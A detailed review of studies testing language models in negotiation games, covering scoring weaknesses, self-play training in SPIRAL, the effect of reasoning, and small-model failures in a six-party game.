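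The model's skill at negotiating with a copy of itself carried over only partly to games with people. When players were scored on their joint total, 89.6% of games between copies ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, compared with 38.0% of games with people. Some of the gap was due to human error, since people did not always read the model's long messages to the end.

Under zero-sum scoring, the model learned to state the other player's share when it should have stated its own. Self-play could not correct this error because when both copies make it, their claims still add up to the pool and the deal counts. With anyone else the claims conflict, and about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal. Good deals were rare under zero-sum scoring, so the few games the researchers could train on included many that had succeeded by accident.

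The method can only reinforce success that already occurs, so it may not work for small models. Liao and colleagues also tried it on two much larger open models, Mixtral 8x7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and neither scored above 0 often enough to improve in the first round.

### Two tests of general models in 2024

Other researchers tested models as released, without training them on a game. Davidson and colleagues had two models negotiate, for example as a landlord and a tenant discussing a rental agreement. Each model had a private table showing how many points it would get for each possible outcome. Before each message, a model wrote a private note that included what it would accept and its estimate of what the other side would accept. The talks lasted at most ten rounds, and if the models failed to agree on even one issue, both scored 0.

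The games differed in how the players' interests were related. On a distributive issue, such as the rent, one side's gain is the other's loss. On a compatible issue both want the same thing but do not know it. Some games combined two issues, and in the integrative ones each side cared more about a different issue. Here are the results for two of the models in games against their own copies, with payoffs as a share of the maximum:

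| Game | GPT-4: deals | GPT-4: payoff per deal | Claude 2: deals | Claude 2: payoff per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distributive issue | 75% | 0.50 | 88% | 0.50 |
| One compatible issue | 58% | 0.99 | 75% | 0.61 |
| Two distributive issues, integrative | 5% | 0.52 | 68% | 0.53 |
| One of each, integrative | 33% | 0.63 | 60% | 0.55 |

The compatible issue is the most informative because both sides want the same thing, so meeting in the middle is a mistake. Both can get everything they want if they discover this. When GPT-4 reached a deal, it nearly always did, while Claude 2 ended up not far above the halfway point. On the single distributive issue, copies of the same model always average 0.50.

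Many games ended without a deal. When models played copies of themselves, the share of games in which both sides' notes matched at the end ranged from 19% for Google's chat-bison to 61% for Claude 2, with GPT-4 at 28%. When a deal also required both sides to write the closing phrase, the highest rate was 40%, for GPT-3.5. The main experiment excluded Meta's Llama 2 models because they reached no agreement in ten attempts at the simplest game.

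When different models played each other, agreement rates converged to between 42% and 50%. GPT-3.5 did best overall, and on a single distributive issue it took 0.61 of the payoff per deal, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4. Claude 2 lost most of its lead in reaching agreements, which supports the researchers' warning about games between copies of the same model.

The private notes come close to a test of theory of mind. Davidson and colleagues counted how often a model's offers were consistent with its own guess about what the other side would accept, and GPT-4 scored 0.92 out of 1. This measures whether the model used its guess, but the guess itself could be wrong.

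Bianchi and colleagues built a platform called NegotiationArena. In its resource-exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each aims to maximise its total resources, and they exchange proposals until one accepts, for up to eight rounds.

The two players hold 60 units between them however they trade, so one player's gain in units is always the other's loss, and neither has private values to discover. The lopsided trades GPT-4 offered, mentioned earlier, were therefore mistakes. It often wrote that it wanted to diversify and offered, for example, 10 X for 3 Y, a loss of 7 units. Diversifying is sensible in most markets, but this game did not reward it.

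The researchers tested the sly and insulting GPT-4 described earlier and another that they told to fake desperation and beg. Each moved second against an ordinary GPT-4. Both won more often in all three of the platform's games, including resource exchange, and begging raised payoffs by up to about 20%. Because the instructions supplied the tactic, the gain is weak evidence that the model can work out how to influence an opponent. It does show that the ordinary GPT-4 would give up points in response to tone alone.

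Two further tests suggest that GPT-4 relied on rules of thumb. In a price negotiation, the researchers raised the buyer's valuation to about ten times the seller's cost. The buyer should have accepted the asking price or offered less, but it offered more than the seller had asked in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 believes it has to meet the other side in the middle.

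The second test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. GPT-4 accepted almost any positive amount, the optimal choice under backward induction. A second version added a turn at the start but kept the last decision the same. In this version, GPT-4 became more likely to refuse as the offer became less fair. Its reasoning in the standard version had sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. It probably remembered the textbook answer, since a player using backward induction would have behaved the same way in both versions.

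### Does reasoning before replying help?

Many models released since then can write out a long chain of private reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) measured how this reasoning affects negotiation. Copies of the same model played each other in three games, in English, German and Italian. One was Deal or No Deal, with three to five kinds of object and at most five messages from each player. In Clean Up, two players who see only their own grids move objects until the grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, two players agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon with a weight limit, without knowing how much the other values each item.

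Their main score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of games played within the rules by the average quality of the outcome. Over all games and languages, reasoning raised GPT-5 from 61.1 to 92.5, at almost four times the cost. GPT-5 mini gained nearly as much, from 61.4 to 90.5, and was the most cost-efficient of the commercial models. These are the scores for Deal or No Deal in English:

| Model | Own points, no reasoning | Own points, reasoning | Joint total, no reasoning | Joint total, reasoning |
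|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26 | 88 | 38 | 87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32 | 61 | 15 | 91 |
| Claude 4 | 82 | 94 | 99 | 94 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 22 | 46 | 24 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 19 | 49 | 30 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 3 | 18 | 4 | 18 |

The comparison is less direct for some models than for others. Llama's reasoning version is a separate model trained on another system's output, which may explain the drop. Each number is also based on 20 games, so small differences mean little.

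Reasoning helped GPT-5 mainly by reducing errors in its final claims. Without reasoning, in 12 of the 20 games it played for its own points, it agreed on one division in conversation and then submitted another. With reasoning, it did this once. It completed 19 deals with reasoning, 14 of them Pareto-optimal, and 5 without, 3 of them Pareto-optimal. With so few games, the difference between those shares is too small to show that reasoning led to better terms. Liao and colleagues found much the same with self-play in 2024.

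Hakimov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning brings real strategic adaptation. The best evidence is what GPT-5 told its partner about its preferences. When both players wanted the highest joint total, it gave its exact values in 19 of 20 games. When each played for its own points, it never gave them, and in 5 games it revealed no preferences at all, so it clearly took the scoring rule into account. It is unknown whether this caution would have won it any points, because it played only against an equally cautious copy of itself.

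Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B was the only small model in the study. In all 40 English games, with or without reasoning, it never sent the other player a message about its preferences and went almost straight to its final claim. In its private reasoning, it often noted correctly that it did not know the other player's values, but it failed to see that it could ask. In German, with reasoning on, it scored 0 because it submitted its claims in English. The rules were strict and a player got no second chance after an error, so this is a harsh test of one model with one prompt. Still, the model failed at a much simpler step than theory of mind or planning, one that training might well fix. In 2026, researchers trained a small model on this game (see the section on SocialRL).

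### What an even split can hide

When each player plays for its own points, Hakimov and colleagues measure a deal's quality by how many more points one player could gain without the other losing any. Each such point lowers the score by 10 from a maximum of 100. In the pool of one book, two hats and three balls, the even split gave A 5 points and B 6. B could have had 10 without A losing any, so 4 points are missing and the quality is 60. That is about what GPT-5 mini scored with reasoning, and more than Qwen-3 did, though this is only one pool. A deal that gives A everything and B nothing would score 100, because B could gain nothing without A losing points, so a high score does not show that both players bargained well.

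Scores in points have the opposite weakness, because a player can score well by closing any reasonable deal. If partners accepted an even split 83% of the time, as entrants in the bargaining competition did, a player that always proposed one would average about 4.2 points, nearly as much as GPT-4 without training. Lewis and colleagues compared their agents with an agent that imitated people, but not with one that always proposed an even split. This comparison would be easy to add, and researchers could then report how many more points a model earns than an even split would give on the deals it completes, and how many deals it loses by asking for more.

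Conversation can also make inference unnecessary, because a player can announce its values and the other player may believe it. Claude 4 and the copy it played against often described their preferences in general terms in their first messages, and then only had to give each item to whichever player valued it more. Testing preference inference would require a partner that hides its values or lies about them.

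The game also requires little planning. Points do not shrink from one round to the next, so a player loses nothing by making a careless opening offer and correcting it later. A player who plans ahead could still exploit the way the game ends. In the version that Liao and colleagues used, either player can stop the conversation by filing a final claim, and the other must then file a matching one or both get 0. Player A could announce that it will claim both hats and two balls, worth 8 points, and file that claim on its next turn. Player B would then have to choose between 6 points and nothing. A model that saw this would be planning, but the strategy might fail, because Lewis and colleagues found with their stubborn agents that people sometimes choose nothing.

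## The Simple Negotiation game and self-play training of small models

Simple Negotiation is another two-player trading game, but only winning counts, whereas players in Deal or No Deal get points for the goods they end up with. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) used Simple Negotiation, tic-tac-toe and a three-card form of poker to train a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play. They describe Simple Negotiation as requiring multi-step planning and theory of mind, and training on it more than doubled the model's win rate. The higher win rate doesn't show whether the model learned either skill, and several of their results suggest that it mostly learned simpler things.

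### The rules

Simple Negotiation comes from TextArena (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of text games for training and testing language models. Models can play the games against each other or against people. Several of TextArena's developers also worked on SPIRAL.

Each player starts with a stock of goods and has private values for them. Liu and colleagues describe the goods as wood and gold, although an appendix to the later version of their paper lists five. TextArena's developer guide, *create game*, includes the prompt for a negotiation game of this kind. The prompt lists the quantity of each good the player has and its value to that player, and instructs the player to trade so as to maximise the total value of its resources. The player can offer a trade, or accept or deny the other player's offer. In SPIRAL, the prompt also includes all earlier moves.

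When a game ends, the training program gives each player a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. The examples below assume that play stops after a fixed number of turns and that the winner is the player whose holdings have gained more value by their own private values.

### Five wood for three gold

Suppose wood is worth 8 points to A and gold 20, while B values them at 12 and 16. If A gives 5 wood for 3 gold, it gives up 40 points and receives 60, a gain of 20. B receives 60 points of wood for 48 points of gold, a gain of 12. Both gain, but A wins because it gains more. If A gives 6 wood for the same gold, it gains 12 and B gains 24, so B wins.

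| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wood for 3 gold | 28 | 0 | A wins |
| 5 wood for 3 gold | 20 | 12 | A wins |
| 6 wood for 3 gold | 12 | 24 | B wins |
| 7 wood for 3 gold | 4 | 36 | B wins |
| 9 wood for 5 gold | 28 | 28 | Draw |
| No trade | 0 | 0 | Draw |

Both players profit at any price between 1.33 and 2.5 wood per gold. A wins if the price is below 1.8, and B wins if it is above. At exactly 1.8, they can trade 9 wood for 5 gold and each gain 28 points, or 56 if they have enough goods to double the trade. In either case, each player's reward is 0, the same as if they had never traded.

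Scoring by wins can even reward a trade that harms both sides. If A gives 3 gold and gets 6 wood, A loses 12 points and B loses 24, so A wins. Guertler and colleagues describe Simple Negotiation as a game about reaching mutually beneficial agreements, but training on wins does not reward mutual benefit. Researchers can avoid this problem by training on the points each side gets from an agreement (see the section on SocialRL).

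### What B can learn from an offer

If each player kept its own points, B could tell from its own values alone that 5 wood for 3 gold is worth accepting. Scoring by wins makes preference inference more important, because B also has to estimate what A gains to know whether it would win.

B can infer from the offer that A's values are probably different from its own, because A would lose 12 points on the trade if they were the same. If A only proposes trades that it gains from, one gold must be worth more to A than 1.67 wood. But B still can't tell who would win. If A values wood at 8 and gold at 20, A gains 20 from the trade and beats B's 12. If A values them at 10 and 18, A gains only 4, and B wins.

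B can try to find out more by denying the offer and asking for 6 wood instead. If A's values are 10 and 18, A would lose 6 points and should refuse. If they are 8 and 20, A would gain 12 points and might accept, which would let B win. If A refuses, B still can't be sure which values are right, because an A with values of 8 and 20 would also refuse if it had worked out how much B stood to gain. B needs second-order theory of mind to weigh that possibility.

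But B can use a much easier strategy, which is to deny every offer and keep asking for 9 wood in return for 1 gold. If A ever accepts, B gains 92 points and wins, and otherwise the game is a draw. This strategy involves no theory of mind or planning, and it almost never loses.

As under zero-sum scoring in Deal or No Deal, two players who understood the scoring and knew each other's values would never agree to a trade that put either one ahead. A win therefore usually means that the loser misjudged the other side's values, misunderstood the scoring, or made an illegal move. The prompt in TextArena's guide could easily cause a model to misunderstand the scoring. A model that follows it and maximises the value of its own goods will give 7 wood for 3 gold, gain 4 points, and lose the game by 32. A trained model that wins more often may have learned to read its opponents, or it may have learned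 that asking for a lot works.

### TextArena's skill labels

TextArena itself also presents Simple Negotiation as a test of theory of mind. Guertler and colleagues give each game up to five weighted labels from a list of ten skills. Simple Negotiation has four: strategic planning, theory of mind, bluffing and adaptability. A model's rating in each game starts at 25 and rises or falls after each match. Its score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games with that label. If two games had the theory of mind label with equal weight, and a model's ratings in them were 30 and 20, its theory of mind score would be 25, regardless of how it won its matches.

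Guertler and colleagues don't describe how the labels were chosen, so the developers probably assigned them by hand. Inconsistencies in the labels also suggest this. Simple Negotiation is labeled for bluffing but not persuasion, while the reverse is true of a similar trading game for more players. The list of games includes memory among the skills for Pig Dice, a dice game, but the summary table has logical reasoning instead. Tic-tac-toe is labeled for strategic planning and logical reasoning but not for spatial reasoning, which Liu and colleagues chose it to test in SPIRAL.

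The labels are sensible guesses about the skills a thoughtful player would use, and they can help someone pick a game. For example, in *textarena 0.7.4*, Guertler (2025) announced a contest for training models on TextArena games that require theory of mind. But the labels are not evidence of how a particular model plays. Guertler and colleagues caution that their early rankings reflect both how well models play and how well they understand the rules and format. Some reasoning models, for instance, revealed their own cards.

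### How SPIRAL trains a model

Liu and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The same model plays both sides of each game, and the prompt specifies whether it is the first or second player. On each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move.

The only reward comes at the end of the game. Training makes everything the winner wrote more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely. All of a player's turns in a game get the same credit, so when the model wins, a careless opening offer gets as much credit as the acceptance that won the game. The model gets no direct reward for correctly guessing the other player's values. It can learn planning or theory of mind only if replies that use them appear more often on the winning side over thousands of games.

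The two roles in a game may not be equally good. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage, so without a correction a model would get credit for wins that came from moving first. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of past results as a separate baseline for each role in each game. After a game with result R, the baseline b becomes 0.95b + 0.05R, and the player's credit is R minus the new baseline.

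Suppose the first player's baseline is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. If the first player wins, its baseline rises to 0.43 and it gets a credit of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If the second player wins, its baseline rises to −0.33 and it gets a credit of 1 − (−0.33) = 1.33, which is more than twice as much because the win was less expected.

Without these baselines, the reasoning that the model wrote before each move shrank from around 3,500 characters to almost nothing after about 200 training steps, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. The baselines kept the reasoning long, but long reasoning isn't necessarily about the opponent.

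A full run took 400 steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 samples in all, and lasted about 25 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Liu and colleagues trained one model on all three games and a separate specialist model on each game.

### Wins against Gemini

To measure progress, they had each model play against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model. (The earlier version of the paper gives several of the same figures for an even cheaper model, Flash-Lite.) These are the win rates in Simple Negotiation:

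| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 8.2% |
| Base model, before training | 15.6% |
| Poker specialist | 28.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 30.5% |
| Three-game model | 33.2% |
| Negotiation specialist | 39.1% |
| Instruct model, no game training | 46.2% |

Liu and colleagues evaluated models over 512 games, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The specialist's rise from 15.6% to 39.1% is therefore too large to be sampling error. The three-game model's result is less certain, because an appendix to the later version gives 56.3% for negotiation, not the 33.2% here. If the three-game model divided its practice evenly, it practiced negotiation only about a third as much as the specialist, which may explain why it won less often.

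The results for the other two specialists are the most useful, because these models had never practised trading. Tic-tac-toe has no goods, offers or hidden information, but practising it raised the win rate in negotiation by 14.9 points, compared with 23.5 points from practising negotiation itself. More than 60% of the negotiation specialist's gain could therefore have come from practice at an unrelated game.

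Tic-tac-toe may teach a model to plan in a way that also helps it negotiate, as Liu and colleagues could reply, but it can't teach the model to infer private values, since the game has none. A simpler explanation is that all three games teach the model to finish its reasoning and then state one legal move in the right form. The instruct model's result supports this explanation. That version of the model has general training in following instructions but none on these games, and it still beat the specialist by 7 points.

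That leaves 8.6 points that the negotiation specialist gained over the tic-tac-toe specialist. Theory of mind might explain some of this gain, but so might knowing how to write an offer, adding up values correctly, or demanding more and conceding less.

### Why Pig Dice points to format

Pig Dice, which none of the models trained on, is a starker example of the same point. A player rolls a die repeatedly to collect points but loses that turn's points on rolling a 1. The base model won 0.2% of its games, while the versions trained on any one of the three games won about 98%.

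Luck matters so much in this game that a player who understands the rules reasonably well should win a fair share of games against anyone, so skill at dice can't explain a change this large. The base model was probably failing to make legal moves, and an opponent that lost 98% of the time must have been making basic mistakes too.

When the specialists played Pig Dice against each other, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won only 1.1%. Liu and colleagues interpret the poker specialist's win rate as evidence that poker had taught it probabilistic reasoning. But even a mediocre player should win more than 1.1% of the time, so the negotiation specialist was probably making a basic mistake, such as never stopping to keep its points. Win rates between models with such basic faults are weak evidence of finer skills.

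### Does negotiation practice help where theory of mind should?

In Simple Negotiation, the specialist won 62.7% of its games against the other two specialists, which won 37.7% and 30.4% of theirs. These win rates average 43.6%. If each pair played equally often, they would average 50% without draws, so about 13% of the games were probably draws. In the rest, the loser could have drawn by refusing to trade.

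Liu and colleagues also tested the specialists on Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other in conversation. TextArena labels this game a test of theory of mind. The negotiation specialist won 55.8% of its games against the other specialists, compared with 48.7% for the tic-tac-toe specialist and 45.4% for the poker specialist. This is the best evidence that some skill at dealing with an opponent carried over to a new game, but the advantage is small and could also come from practice at writing offers and replies, since the new game consists of conversation.

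If negotiation practice had improved theory of mind in general, the specialist should also have gained most in other games with hidden information. The earlier version of the paper has the figures to check this. They come from games against Gemini:

| Game | Theory of mind label | Base model | Negotiation specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Negotiation | Yes | 15.6% | 39.1% |
| Kuhn Poker | Yes | 21.5% | 16.8% |
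| Liar's Dice | Yes | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 17.5% | 27.7% |
| Connect Four | No | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| Snake | No | 20.6% | 34.8% |

The results are nearly the opposite of what one would expect. The specialist improved by 10 to 14 points in the three games without the label, where players can see the whole board. It did slightly worse than the untrained model in Kuhn Poker, the three-card game, and in Liar's Dice, where players make claims about dice that others can't see. These two declines are near the margin of error, so they may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

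Perhaps theory of mind in a negotiation is a different skill from reading a bluff. If so, the term "theory of mind" covers games that test different skills, and a high score in one is weak evidence of ability in the others. Or perhaps the specialist learned to play legally and bargain hard without learning theory of mind.

The three-game model scored 51.4% in Liar's Dice, far more than any of the specialists. Liu and colleagues conclude that practice at different games combines into more flexible reasoning. They may be right, but this model had also practised two other games, so its success can't be credited to negotiation.

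### The gain in mathematics

SPIRAL drew more attention for the effect of self-play on general reasoning than for its negotiation results. In the later version of the paper, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Six of the benchmarks test mathematics, one tests graduate-level science, and one covers many subjects. The training games contained no problems of this kind, which makes the gain a notable case of transfer.

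The earlier version, in which the averages are slightly lower, shows how much each game contributed:

| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| Imitation of a larger model's winning games | 38.4 |
| Negotiation | 40.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 |
| Poker | 41.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker | 42.7 |
| All three games | 42.3 |

Training on Simple Negotiation alone raised the average by 6.9 points, less than training on either of the other games did. When it was added to the other two, the average fell by 0.4 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Two of the benchmarks are sets of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and one more correct answer in either raises the overall average by about 0.4 points.

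The gain is unlikely to come from reasoning about other players, because tic-tac-toe produced as much of it as poker did. Liu and colleagues offer three explanations: an opponent that keeps changing makes memorised moves useless, games train basic reasoning without the distraction of subject matter, and the model gets used to reasoning in a set format before it answers. The third explanation fits the results best, because a base model has had little practice at working through a problem and then stating a final answer, and all three games provide that practice. Training the model only to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, including the larger model's reasoning, improved scores by 5.3 points.

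A model that already reasons at length should then gain less from this training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned to reason from the output of a much larger one, did gain less, improving from 59.7 to 61.7 after training on the three games. Over half of that increase came from three more correct answers on one 30-problem set. The model's high starting score may also have left less room to improve.

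### Self-play compared with a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues argue that the model improved because its opponent improved with it. They tested this by also training models against fixed opponents, but only on poker.

The first opponent was a program that made random legal moves. Training against it failed completely, again because of format. The program never makes an illegal move, so a model can win only if it makes none itself in the whole game. A model that writes a legal move half the time will get through four moves in a row in only one game in 16, so it wins too rarely to learn. In self-play, the other side makes just as many mistakes, so the model has some wins to learn from even at the start.

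The other two opponents were language models, Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They sometimes made illegal moves too, which gave the model its first wins. Against Gemini, it won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. But this success carried over poorly to other tasks. After training against Gemini, the model averaged 37.6 on the benchmarks, compared with 41.4 after self-play. Training against Mistral left the average at 32.8, no better than before. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the weaknesses of one opponent.

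This interpretation is reasonable and matches the worry that a good negotiation score may depend on a soft opponent, but it isn't the only one. The model that trained against Gemini won almost nothing at first, so it had little to learn from for part of its 400 steps. With a longer run or an easier first opponent, it might have caught up. As further support, Liu and colleagues note that the self-play model kept winning 50% to 52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. They take this to mean that both were improving together, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half of its games against its recent self.

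It is also unclear whether the result would hold for negotiation, where copies of a model can share a mistake that neither exposes, as happened when Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 under zero-sum scoring. SPIRAL's Simple Negotiation specialist did improve against an outside opponent, so it avoided that outcome, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. SPIRAL's training discourages whatever the loser wrote, while Liao and colleagues reinforced only their better games. In Simple Negotiation, the goods also change hands when a player accepts an offer, so two copies make no separate final claims that they could get wrong in the same way. Repeating the fixed-opponent comparison on Simple Negotiation, with test opponents that none of the models had faced in training, would show whether self-play helps a negotiator or mainly helps a model that is still learning to make legal moves.

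### What the model wrote while it played

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of better reasoning in the model's text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort the reasoning from 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems into three patterns: going through cases one by one, calculating expected values, and recognising patterns. During training, the share with expected-value calculations rose from 15% to 78% for games and from 12% to 28% for mathematics solutions.

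All 290 games were poker, and the model had won most of them. In one of the printed examples, the model holds a jack, the lowest card, and compares folding, which loses 1 chip, with calling a bet, which loses 2. This reasoning is sound, but it is about the cards and doesn't require the model to consider what the other player wants or believes.

Only the example of pattern recognition concerns the opponent. The model, again with a jack, refers to the other player's having held a king and won in both earlier rounds. It concludes that betting might exploit that player's habit of calling aggressively. But a jack loses to both other cards, so a bet can win only if the opponent folds, which a player who calls aggressively seldom does. The model inferred a habit of its opponent but drew the wrong conclusion from it, much like the models that could predict a move in rock, paper, scissors but failed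 to play the winning reply.

Liu and colleagues did not analyze negotiation in a similar way or test whether the specialist could tell how much its opponent valued the goods. The wood and gold example suggests a simple test. The specialist would play B and receive the same offer, 5 wood for 3 gold, from an A whose values are 8 and 20 and from an A whose values are 10 and 18. It should refuse the offer from the first A and accept it from the second. If it fails, adding A's values to the prompt would show whether it can't infer them or can't use them.

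## A multi-party negotiation game repeated with small models

Negotiating with several parties is harder than negotiating with one, because a player has more sets of preferences to infer and a deal that pleases most of the parties can still fail. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) presents a game of this kind for six language models as a test of arithmetic, planning and theory of mind. Two groups have since repeated it with smaller models and found that many small models do badly because they can't follow the format, and that some larger ones do well without negotiating.

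### Six parties, five issues

The game adapts an exercise for teaching people to negotiate. In one version, a company wants to build a coastal sports complex. The other parties are a ministry that would pay a grant, an environmental group, a workers' union, the neighbouring cities and the local governor. The six parties have to settle the size of the grant, the location, the level of environmental protection, the compensation for the cities and the share of jobs reserved for union members. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

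Each party has a secret score for every option, and its best possible deal is worth 100 points. It also has a minimum score, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The company opens with its ideal deal. The parties then speak one at a time for 24 rounds, so each gets four turns. On each turn, a model sees the last six messages and writes private reasoning, a public answer and a private plan for its next turn. At the end, the company proposes a final deal. The deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimums, including the company and the ministry, which both have a veto.

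The three proposals below are scored with the published score sheets. All three choose a mixed onshore and offshore location and reserve half the jobs for the union.

| Party | Minimum | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company (veto) | 55 | 64 | 57 | 58 |
| Ministry (veto) | 65 | 76 | 81 | 58 |
| Cities | 31 | 48 | 48 | 55 |
| Environmental group | 50 | 47 | 77 | 77 |
| Governor | 30 | 62 | 54 | 62 |
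| Union | 50 | 71 | 71 | 79 |
| Result | | Passes with five | Passes with all six | Fails |

Deal 1 includes a grant of £1.5 billion, compensation of £200 million and measures to protect local wildlife. Deal 2 is the same except that the company also pays to improve the environment. The company loses 7 points by doing this, but the environmental group then supports the deal and the company gets a 10-point bonus for a unanimous agreement, so it ends up with 67 points instead of 64. Deal 3 raises the grant to £2 billion and the compensation to £300 million. Five parties would accept it, but the ministry would not, so it fails.

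Under these rules, 55 of the 720 deals pass, 12 of them unanimously. A company that picked its final deal at random would succeed 7.6% of the time.

### The original results

In the original study, GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20% when each played all six parties. Abdelnabi and colleagues left out two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, because they did not follow the basic format.

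The prompt could ask a model to take up to five steps before it answered: score the recent proposals, infer what the other parties prefer, list three candidate deals, select one, and plan for the next turn. GPT-4 did best without the steps for scoring proposals and listing candidates. When Abdelnabi and colleagues also removed the step for inferring preferences, its success rate fell from 81% to 60%. Removing only that step lowered GPT-3.5's success rate from 20% to 0%. The researchers took both drops as a sign that theory of mind helps.

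With about 20 games per setting, GPT-4's drop of 21 points is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. Other steps made more difference. Removing the instruction to score recent proposals raised GPT-4 from 45% to 81%. With all five steps it reached only 15%, compared with 25% with none.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran a fuller test, with 20 games for each of the 16 ways of keeping or dropping four of the steps. Averaged over the other settings, GPT-4o Mini had a success rate of 53% with the step that asks about the others' preferences and 43% without it. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had rates of 86% and 88%. GPT-4o Mini's best single result, 65%, came with all four steps removed. The step may help some models a little, but GPT-4's drop is not a general result.

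### From 1.5 to 70 billion parameters

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and GPT-4o Mini in ten games each. In the table, a failed run is one the model could not complete in a readable form, and a bad proposal gives the proposer less than its own minimum.

| Model | Parameters | Success | Failed runs | Bad proposals | Turns that exposed private text |
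|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Undisclosed | 80% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 70% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 40% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 60% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 30% | 0% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 | 13B | Not reported | 80% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 44% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 30% | 0% | 14% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 7B | 0% | 0% | 48% | 43% |
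| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 30% | 60% | 20% | 67% |

García and colleagues conclude that larger models generally do better. The success rates support this only loosely, since three successes in ten games are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the older Llama 3 with 70 billion. The other measures differ much more clearly by size. Every open model above 13 billion parameters completed all its games and almost never exposed its private text, while every model below 10 billion exposed its private text in more than a third of its turns.

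GPT-4o Mini, the best performer, could be an exception. García and colleagues cite an outside estimate that it has about 8 billion parameters, which would make it a small model, but OpenAI has not published its size.

The success rates are also hard to compare because they seem to use different denominators. The 44% for Llama 3.1 fits four successes in nine completed games. The 30% for the smallest Qwen model fits three successes in all ten games, though the model completed only four. If so, it succeeded in 75% of the games it completed, and all three deals were unanimous.

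### How small models fail

A program uses tags to find the private reasoning, the public answer and the proposed deal in each model's response. The smallest Qwen model often wrote the word "answer" in bold instead of using the tags, or invented tags of its own. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B sometimes drifted into long monologues or strings of random words. Neither problem is much evidence of whether a model understood the other parties. The program also misread some sensible proposals, for example when a model described a loan in words instead of giving the code for that option.

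DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B failed differently. It completed all ten games, but almost half of its proposals were worse for the proposer than no deal. This looks like a failure to add up its own points, which a model has to do before theory of mind can help much. In the study by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from the same source succeeded in 95% of 20 games.

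Format errors can also make the game easier. If a model left out the tags, the original program showed the model's whole response to the other parties, including its private reasoning and sometimes its scores. The others then didn't need to infer what it wanted. The original leakage measure, which used another language model to look for revealed scores, missed much of this. It flagged 7% of the turns by Qwen 2.5 7B, while García and colleagues found exposed private text in 46%.

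Carrasco Pollo and colleagues rewrote the program to tolerate minor format errors and to stop the game if it could find no public answer. After the change, all four small models exposed private text in less than 1% of turns:

| Model | Parameters | Success before | Turns exposed before | Success after | Failed runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 10% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 65% | 45% | 44% | 10% |
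| Llama 3 | 8B | 25% | 69% | 35% | 0% |
| Ministral | 8B | 25% | 7% | 22% | 10% |

They say that success rates fell because the parties could no longer read one another's private text. That may be true of Qwen, but Phi and Llama improved. With 20 games per model, none of these changes is certain. Still, the bug could plausibly hurt one model and help another, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every small model's score.

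### A measure of fairness

A deal can pass while leaving one party below its minimum, so García and colleagues also measured how unevenly the parties scored. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the sum of the absolute differences between every ordered pair of scores, divided by 2n² times the average score, where n is the number of parties. A value of 0 means all scores are equal, and higher values mean more inequality.

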